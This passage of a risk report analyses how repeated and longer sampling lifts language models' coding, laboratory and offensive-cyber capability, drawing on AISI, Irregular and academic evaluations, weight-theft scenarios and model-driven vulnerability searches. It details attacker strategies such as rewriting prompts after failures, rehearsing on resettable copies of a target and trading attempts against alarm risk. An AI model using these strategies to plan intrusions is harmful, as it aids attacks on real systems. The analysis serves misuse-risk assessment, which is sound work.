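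Weaker models produced more false positives. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that also passed the extended ones rose almost linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. The researchers read some of the failures and found ordinary programming mistakes. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

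More attempts cannot remove these errors, as the formula at the end of the last section shows. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among the answers that the verifier accepts, the weak model can never match the strong one by resampling with that verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several of the models they compared with GPT-4o.

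The values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval make a good example. They divided the tasks into two groups. The model got 87% of its attempts right on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% right on the hard ones. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures:

- With one attempt and no tests, the model is right on 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13, or 56% of tasks.
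- With unlimited attempts, accepted programs are right 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25), or 96% of the time, on easy tasks.
- On hard tasks they are right 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25), or 37% of the time.
- Over all tasks, unlimited attempts therefore reach 0.58 × 0.96 + 0.42 × 0.37, or about 72%.

No amount of hardware lets a user of this model match one that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. The model is also close to its ceiling by the tenth attempt. By then the tests have accepted some program for about 99% of the hard tasks, so a user who can make 10,000 attempts gains almost nothing over a user who can make ten.

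Better tests raise the limit on accuracy much more than additional hardware does. If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong programs instead of 25%, the same model with unlimited attempts would be right on about 97% of tasks. The limit that no amount of computation can overcome therefore applies only when the verifier is fixed. Someone who can run a second, more thorough check can discard the false positives and keep sampling. For nearly half of the HumanEval tasks in the analysis, the original tests accepted a substantial number of wrong programs, and most of the effect came from tasks like these.

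### When mistakes are costly

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a user should make if accepting a wrong answer does some harm, even if attempts cost nothing. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong one accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

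An extra attempt can do harm because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a task is hard is 42% before the first attempt, 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. An accepted program on a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should therefore give up after two rejections.

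For some models, however, including the Code Llama family, the share of false positives rose slowly with the number of attempts, and the best maximum number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for a mistake was small. With no penalty, more attempts never hurt. A misuser faces a small penalty when the target can be reset, but may lose the whole opportunity through a wrong answer when the target allows only one attempt.

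These experiments involved short programs, human-written tests and models that are now old. Stroebl and colleagues left open how tests written by a language model would perform. Anyone applying their results to another kind of task would have to measure the false positives again.

### Longer attempts by newer models

Current models can work on one problem for millions of tokens, using tools and revising their answers as they go, so extra computation can go into longer attempts instead of more attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of using that computation. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On all but two sets of cybersecurity tasks, they tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus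 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

The researchers chose five test sets. TerminalBench tests work at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields, and the researchers removed the multiple-choice ones so that a model couldn't guess the answers from the options. HealthBench tests medical advice, which a language model grades against a list of points written by physicians.

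Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In five of the ten attempts, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, or its score on HealthBench, and the attempt ended when it succeeded.

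The table gives averages over the six models. Gains are in percentage points, and the last two columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones that together use the same total number of tokens.

| Test set | Tasks | Token budget, usual and tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from submitting again | Solved by one long attempt | Solved by at least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
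| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Larger token budgets helped a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Larger budgets helped little on the two software sets, but the usual budgets there were already large and the researchers at most doubled them.

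HealthBench scores barely improved with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. They did improve with further submissions and with separate attempts, which suggests that a model's first piece of medical advice is often not its best, but that long deliberation doesn't improve it much.

### Who knows which answer was right

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on whether the model eventually succeeded.

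Even the results without feedback assume a perfect verifier at the end, because an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was right. A real user would have to know which submission was right. When only the first or the last submission counted, scores fell on most of the test sets. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a right answer once they had it. A language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some test sets. This is more promising for a general-purpose verifier than the reward model's result in 2024, but it comes from a small pilot.

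Grading errors may also have inflated the HealthBench figures. McFadyen and colleagues regraded a sample of answers with two stronger models. Where those two agreed, the original grader had scored 17% of answers too high and 18% too low, in each case by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks is 1. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out, as they would in an average score. But a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts passes the threshold, so upward errors should raise the solve rate more than downward errors lower it. Some of the rise from 50% to 78% could therefore be grading noise, although the errors were concentrated on particular questions, which limits the effect. The results for Humanity's Last Exam are more reliable, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in the sample.

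### Serial and parallel compute

Ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total token budget was large enough. The threshold was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the three benchmarks that involve long work with tools, it was several million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro more than 20 million. Below that, each of the ten attempts ran out of tokens before it made useful progress. A user with a hard software task therefore does better by first making one attempt of adequate length, which a metered customer can also do, and only then adding more attempts.

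Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The comparison holds the total number of tokens fixed, so it doesn't rule out gains from running more attempts at full length. A user with ten times the hardware could run ten full-length attempts and would solve at least as many tasks as with one, provided they could recognise a success. But newer models solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves fewer for later attempts to solve.

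### Whether training narrows a model's answers

Another reason newer models might gain less from very large numbers of attempts is that developers now train them heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem multiple times, a verifier marks the attempts, and the training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. This raises the single-attempt success rate but may also make the model's answers less varied.

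Training can raise a model's average success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of attempts at one problem and 1% at another. After training, it succeeds on 90% of attempts at the first and never at the second. Its average single-attempt success rate has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the model would almost certainly have solved both before training and only the first afterward.

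*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern on several sets of mathematics problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models, the versions before that training, overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and training uses groups of eight attempts, more than nine in ten groups contain no success. Training then has nothing to reinforce on that problem, but it keeps changing the model to suit the others. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of these rare solutions. An alternative that kept the model close to its original behaviour on such problems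 preserved them, so the narrowing may be avoidable.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes that the trained models have lost any ability. It argues that coverage counts right answers that come from faulty reasoning, and that base models with hundreds of attempts may collect many of those. When its experiments required both the answer and the reasoning to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts.

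This objection has some force for mathematics problems with short answers, like those that Pythia-160M may have guessed. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning behind rare right answers, which counts against the objection, but they checked only a handful of these answers, on school-level problems. The dispute matters less for misuse than for theories of reasoning, because a person who gets a working program will not care how the model arrived at it.

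A third position is that the narrowing depends on how developers choose the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems used at each stage of training, can extend what a model can solve. The paper sensibly proposes settling the question by checking whether problems that the base model failed to solve in some large number of attempts become solvable in the same number after training. The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues can't settle it because it included no base models and gave the short attempts smaller token budgets.

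If reinforcement learning does narrow a model's answers, a thief who steals only the finished model would gain less from 10,000 attempts than the older experiments suggest. The base model could then be more useful for problems where success is very rare, although it would do worse on a first attempt. Developers would then have a reason to guard the base model's weights as carefully as the finished model's.

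### Tasks without a quick check

Many harmful tasks have no equivalent of software tests. Laboratory work is the clearest case, because a written procedure can look right and still fail, and testing it takes time, equipment and materials.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for recipes for a new glue. One recipe in a hundred works, and each glue has to set for a week before the chemist can test it. The model can write 10,000 recipes in an afternoon, but the chemist can't tell which ones work without testing them, and needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of finding one that does. Running the tests one at a time would take nearly six years. Running ten at once would shorten that to about seven months but use just as much material.

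If a second model could cheaply screen the recipes first, passing every good one and 10% of the bad ones, 32 tests would be enough. If it passed only 1% of the bad ones, five would be enough. In both cases the chemist needs only about 300 recipes to begin with, which a metered service could easily supply. The reduction in testing therefore comes from the quality of the screening, not from unlimited sampling.

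Unlimited sampling would matter more if only one recipe in 10,000 worked, but a preliminary check that wrongly passed 1% of bad recipes would then still leave about 300 weekly tests. To reduce that to a handful, the check could pass no more than about one bad recipe in 10,000. Even this calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of those made by the model that wrote the recipes, which is generous because two language models may well share misconceptions. Of the test sets that McFadyen and colleagues used, HealthBench is the closest to expert advice, and it was also where the models were worst at keeping their own good answers.

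Good recipes can also fail in laboratory tests, and a failure doesn't show whether the recipe or the person was at fault. If an unskilled person carries out a good recipe correctly only one time in ten, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of success rises from 299 to 2,995.

There is one large experiment on how much language models help unskilled people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that would normally block some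 biological questions. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

The participants could repeat each lab task as often as time allowed, but the trial did not test repeated sampling from a model. Testing that would have required a third group, working from procedures that someone had selected from many attempts by the model.

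## Experiments in offensive cybersecurity

Intruders can usually tell quickly and clearly whether they have broken into a computer system, for example by checking whether they can read a protected file. Laboratory work lacks such a sign of success. Researchers mostly test language models' ability to break into systems with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the author builds a weakness into a program or a small network and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. A model that submits the right flag has almost certainly found a way in, so the false positives that held back the coding experiments hardly matter here.

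Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that this reliable verifier makes security unusually well suited to repeated attempts. They give an estimate that attackers collect more than a billion dollars a year from ransomware alone, and they add that many companies pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Even a very large computing bill could therefore pay for itself.

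### Resettable and one-shot targets

How much repetition helps also depends on the target. A copy of a program on the attacker's own machine is a resettable target. After a failed attack, the attacker can restore it and try again from the same state without anyone else learning of the failure. A company's login page is a one-shot target, because the account may be locked after a few wrong passwords.

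An attacker who gets only one try at a target can sometimes do part of the work on an imitation that can be reset. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who study a target, build an imitation of it and improve their model on the imitation before attacking the real target. Unlimited sampling helps with this practice, but the results transfer only to the extent that the imitation matches the target.

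Against a target that reacts, there is a limit on what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with no limit on attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) d)

This is the earlier formula for false positives, with an alarm in place of a wrongly accepted answer. If p is 1% and d is 5%, the chance is 17%, and 19 times in 20 either the success or the alarm comes within 49 attempts. A budget of 10,000 attempts is then worth barely more than a budget of 50. Raising p to 10%, through a better model or a good rehearsal, lifts the chance to 69%. (An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can get round this limit to some extent by making one attempt at each of many.)

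Two groups of researchers use the word "stateful" differently. Wei and colleagues call a one-shot target stateful because it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, and a resettable target non-stateful. McFadyen and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), call a task stateful if the model works in an environment that persists during one attempt, such as a command line where files stay where the model put them. Every new attempt still begins from a fresh copy. A capture-the-flag exercise that a user can restart is therefore non-stateful for Wei and colleagues but stateful for McFadyen and colleagues. McFadyen and colleagues' finding that parallel attempts help least on stateful tasks does not apply to targets that lock an intruder out.

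### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues studied how much an attacker could improve a model with a small amount of computing and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three sets of exercises. InterCode CTF has 100 exercises from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a competition run by New York University, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. On all three sets, the model solved more exercises when it could make up to ten attempts at each. It also solved more when each attempt allowed more rounds (a round is one command and its result). The gains shrank as attempts and rounds increased, and in long attempts the model often got stuck repeating the same command.

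For a closer comparison, the researchers used InterCode CTF alone. They dropped ten broken exercises, set 54 aside for development and tested on the remaining 36. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model solved 58% of the test exercises on average. The researchers then gave it a budget of eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and compared five ways to use it. Eight GPU-hours is one chip running for eight hours or four chips running for two, and cost less than $36 to rent.

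| Use of the computing | Possible with a one-shot target? | What eight GPU-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | No | Up to 33 attempts per exercise |
| Allowing more rounds per attempt | Yes | Gains up to 40 rounds (2.5 GPU-hours), none beyond |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | No | Up to 15 attempts per exercise |
| Training the model on its own successes | Yes, beforehand | One course of training (7.1 GPU-hours with testing) |
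| Redesigning the workflow, the sequence in which the model plans and uses its tools | Yes, beforehand | About three redesigns |

Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best. The same model read the record of what it had tried and revised its instructions for the next attempt. This beat plain repetition even though the budget covered fewer than half as many attempts. The best result raised the share of exercises solved from 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Plain repetition and longer attempts also gave large gains. The two methods that prepare the model beforehand used most of the budget before the real attempts began, leaving enough for at most three.

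A 40% gain is modest given that the baseline had one attempt and the best methods had many. If every exercise had been equally hard, two plain attempts would have reached 82%. Much of the budget evidently went on exercises that the model rarely or never solved, which is consistent with the power law in the mathematics section. The more useful finding is that an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula for independent attempts predicts, so a test that counts only independent attempts will underestimate such an attacker.

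The training result resembles, on a small scale, the dispute about reinforcement learning in the last section. The researchers trained the model on just 33 of its own successful attempts. Five passes over these improved its results on the test exercises at every number of attempts they tried. Ten passes gave a better single-attempt success rate on the development exercises but a worse result with many attempts, because the model's answers had become less varied. Someone who plans to sample many times would therefore do better with less training.

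Training is the only one of the five methods that requires control of the weights, though some providers sell a form of it. A paying customer can do the other four through a hosted service, provided the service doesn't refuse or intervene. A metered customer could also easily make the experiment's 33 attempts per exercise.

These results come from one model, now well behind the best, and 36 exercises for teenagers, so each exercise changes the score by almost three percentage points. The researchers' margins of error account for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of exercises. They also did not test a target that reacts. To represent an attacker with only one try, they counted a single attempt at the same resettable exercises, which accounts for the loss of retries but not for alarms or locked accounts.

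### Attempts of fifty million tokens

An attempt of 20 rounds is very short by current standards. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. Each used some of its own private exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds.

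According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed a model's result on such tasks until late 2025. Older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

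The average attempt at AISI's limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy exercises to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. An individual could afford that for a single target, but a government institute that needs many attempts at many tasks would pay more.

AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At the same rate, adding another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt, 25 times as many.

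McFadyen and colleagues extended these findings in June 2026. They tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, with five attempts at each exercise. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, although the threshold for improvement was low, at one percentage point or more per tenfold increase in the token budget.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted an exercise as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of its five attempts. They estimated that the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have an exercise of average difficulty within reach. On exercises within reach, the newest model also succeeded more often and used about a quarter as many output tokens. A thief with an older stolen model therefore gets less from the same number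 of tokens than a customer with the latest model.

### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an analysis from July 2026, puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with 50 million, so twenty times the tokens gives about seven times the task length. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The field also appears to move faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

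The 14-hour figure is quite uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the longest task in this collection at 12 hours and only six tasks at 8 hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also said in May that horizons were impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the best models succeeded at nearly every task when the limit was removed.

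The two analyses are also somewhat in tension at the lower budget. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. That result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same budget. The July analysis may have used other tasks or a different statistical fit. It seems safe to conclude that larger budgets lengthen the tasks a model can finish, and that AISI's isolated exercises have become too easy to show by how much for the very best models.

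AISI found a plausible reason for the effect. It looked at 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a US organisation that measures what AI models can do. The fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Long tasks take many steps and each step uses tokens, so a user whose attempts are all too short will fail however many they make. But this apparent minimum comes from a modest number of attempts per task. With 10,000 attempts, a user might find a shortcut that none of these models found.

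### A simulated attack on a company

A real intrusion combines many skills that capture-the-flag exercises test one at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours. In its tests, no model completed the chain with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The usual limit is 100 million tokens per attempt.

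AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first completions, in April 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI's US counterpart, adds Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers tested the model shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights.

| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Attempts that finished |
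|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

UK AISI / CAISI also report that the two best publicly released closed models, which they do not name, had finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives an earlier count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5.

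Models generally got further along the chain with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues cite the March 2026 paper describing the range, by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, as an example of strong gains from extra computing. In their own analysis of five models, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, probably because it lacked the skill to go further. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high average, with few steps left to complete.

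A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that completes the chain in one attempt in ten would get past each step 93% of the time, and a model that completes it in six in ten would do so 98.4% of the time. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore greatly increase the number of completions. A long attempt improves reliability because the model can retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress, like the user in the mathematics section who restores the state after each failure.

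Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. Mythos Preview's improvement from three completions to six could be luck, since two versions with the same true rate of 45% would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Kimi K3's single completion is consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 400 and 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A 95% chance of finishing at least once would take six attempts at the top of that range and about 1,200 at the bottom. This range matters for estimating what unlimited sampling adds, because a metered customer can easily make six attempts at a long task but may not be able to make 1,200.

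Other results also suggest caution in interpreting Kimi K3's success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was more reliable on long tasks than earlier open-weight models but solved none of the exercises in Irregular's harder collection. It made progress on them but failed to turn a promising lead into a working attack.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

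Most of the security results so far concern longer attempts, and there is little evidence on the value of more attempts. AISI's curves show the average success of a single attempt as its token budget grows, so averaging over more attempts would make them more precise but not higher. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones on five other sets of tasks, but left security out because AISI had collected those data under slightly different conditions.

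The Last Ones shows why a user needs to make each attempt long enough before adding more attempts. Suppose a user has 100 million tokens and a model that finishes three in ten attempts of that length. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, because AISI has seen no completion below 30 million. One attempt of 100 million tokens has a 30% chance of finishing. With a billion tokens, the user can make ten attempts of that length, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one finishes is 97%.

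When short attempts sometimes succeed, the choice between short and long attempts is less obvious. Irregular proposes comparing them by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a short attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a long one costs $10 and succeeds 25% of the time. A success then costs $20 on average with short attempts and $40 with long ones, so a user whose target can be reset does better with many short attempts. If short attempts succeeded only 1% of the time, a success would cost $200 on average, and long attempts would be the better choice.

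In its tests on difficult exercises, AISI found that cost per success first fell and then rose as the token budget for each attempt grew. Very short attempts almost never succeed, and very long ones waste tokens after the model has made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. A user who knows which budget gives the lowest cost per success would stop each attempt at that point and start a new one. A user with only one chance at a target can't restart, so it makes sense to let the attempt run as long as it is making progress.

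A cheap model with many attempts might also compete with an expensive one, as DeepSeek's model did on software faults in 2024. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt of 100 million tokens at a simulated network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, one attempt with Opus costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. If its chance of finishing is close to zero, 71 attempts will not help. AISI made about ten attempts per model, which is too few to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a hundred.

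A weight holder's advantage over a metered customer is on tasks that need hundreds or thousands of attempts, and none of these security experiments went that far. Wei and colleagues made at most a few dozen attempts per exercise, the earlier security evaluations they list used between 3 and 30, and AISI made 5 or 10. The coding experiments did make hundreds or thousands of attempts, but with much weaker models. Applying their curves to security requires assuming that security tasks have a similar spread of difficulty, which nobody has checked.

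### Networks without defenders

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. The model also starts inside the network, and the network's designers ensured that a path to the end exists. A real target may have no weakness that the model could find. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody has given it access.

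Defenders would reduce the value of long attempts as well as repeated ones. An attempt of tens of millions of tokens can include many failed steps, which carry no penalty in AISI's simulation beyond the tokens they use. Suppose a full attempt involves 100 failed steps, each with a 1% chance of alerting somebody. The model would then go unnoticed in only 37% of attempts. If it would have finished 30% of its attempts on an undefended network, it would now finish about 11%, assuming that failed steps are as common in successful attempts as in unsuccessful ones. The first alert may also end all later attempts.

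The models in these experiments get more helpful feedback than a real intruder can always expect. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model learned whether it had completed the task, although it got no hints about partial progress. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model also learns at the end whether it succeeded. A real intruder may not know whether stolen data are genuine, or whether a system that was easy to enter is a trap. AISI says it is building simulations with active monitoring and defences, which should give a better idea of how much these differences matter.

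The lack of defenders in capture-the-flag exercises matters less when an attacker is studying a copy of a program on their own machine. There, the attacker faces no security staff, sets off no alarms, and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The results are therefore a better guide to this kind of work than to attacks on live networks, although the exercises still guarantee that there is something to find.

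### The value of computing and the value of theft

In these experiments, only Wei and colleagues are known to have run the model on hardware they controlled. AISI's results come mostly from closed models running on their providers' systems, so they measure the effect of more computing. A customer with permission to do security work could get the same rise in success by buying a 50-million-token attempt from the same provider.

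In the joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI turned off the safeguards around the closed US models to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the results come closer to what someone with stolen weights could achieve than to what an ordinary customer would get. But the researchers did not measure the difference, because they did not run the same tasks with the safeguards on and a customer's limits in place. That comparison would show how much of a thief's advantage comes from the lack of refusals and how much from the lack of a quota.

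Open-weight models give some idea of what a thief would gain from the model itself. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On isolated exercises, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used more exercises, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

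Larger budgets did not help the open-weight models catch up, because the closed models gained as well. Someone who can download GLM-5.2 already has unlimited, unmonitored sampling from a capable model. Stealing a leading closed model would improve the quality of each attempt by several months of progress, but would not give them more freedom to repeat attempts. The improvement would probably be larger if the stolen model were Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, because no open-weight model in AISI's comparison had matched their jump in ability.

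## Reports from searches for flaws in real software

Someone searching real software can't be sure it has a flaw, and there is no hidden flag to confirm a discovery. Even so, several researchers and companies have published accounts of running models over code hundreds of times to look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, read its data or take control of it. They nearly always did this to get the flaws fixed.

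### A hundred runs over the same code

The most complete counts come from the blog of one security researcher, Heelan. His post *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a 2025 experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. He had already found a vulnerability by hand in the Linux operating system's code for sharing files over a network, and he wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code containing the vulnerability and ran the same request 100 times.

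o3 reported the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and concluded in 66 that there wasn't one. It also produced 28 false reports. These add up to 102, perhaps because one run can contain more than one report. At this rate, a true report takes 12.5 runs on average, and 36 runs give a 95% chance of at least one. There were 3.5 false reports for every true one, so if a report takes half an hour to check, finding each true report means spending nearly two hours on false ones. A majority vote would have missed the flaw, since the most common answer was that the code had none.

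Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, and only one of 100 runs found the known flaw. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 runs. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would mean 25 hours of checking for each true report. So the number of runs needed rose eightfold, and the checking per true report about fourteenfold. These figures are rough, because one success in 100 runs is consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 18.

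Through repetition, Heelan also found a second real vulnerability, one he hadn't known about, among the reports from the larger test. But he was a paying customer of OpenAI, and the hundred runs used only about 10 million input tokens in total, so metered access already gives this benefit. A better model also saved a lot of repetition. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model from Anthropic, found the known flaw in 3 of 100 runs of the smaller test, so it would need 99 runs to match what o3 achieves in 36.

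### Larger searches

By 2026 a run was usually a long session in which the model could test its guesses on the program itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's searches, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) covers a search of the Firefox browser. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the US military research agency DARPA, gives totals for the 2025 final of the agency's AI Cyber Challenge. Teams in this contest built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws for the systems to find.

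| Search | Runs | Flaws found | False reports | Cost | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 1,000 | A serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Not given | Under $20,000 | Contractors check the most severe findings |
| FFmpeg, video software | Several hundred | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | None so far | About $10,000 | As above |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, all teams | 1.9 million model queries | 54 planted, 18 real | Not given | $359,000 | None during the contest |
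| Firefox 150 | Not given | 271 | Not given | Not given | Over 100 people contributed code |

The OpenBSD run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The cost of the whole search is a fairer measure. If the search produced 40 findings, that comes to at most $500 per finding. Anthropic also pointed the thousand runs at different files so that they wouldn't keep finding the same flaw, which makes the search closer to one attempt at each of many tasks than to a thousand attempts at one task.

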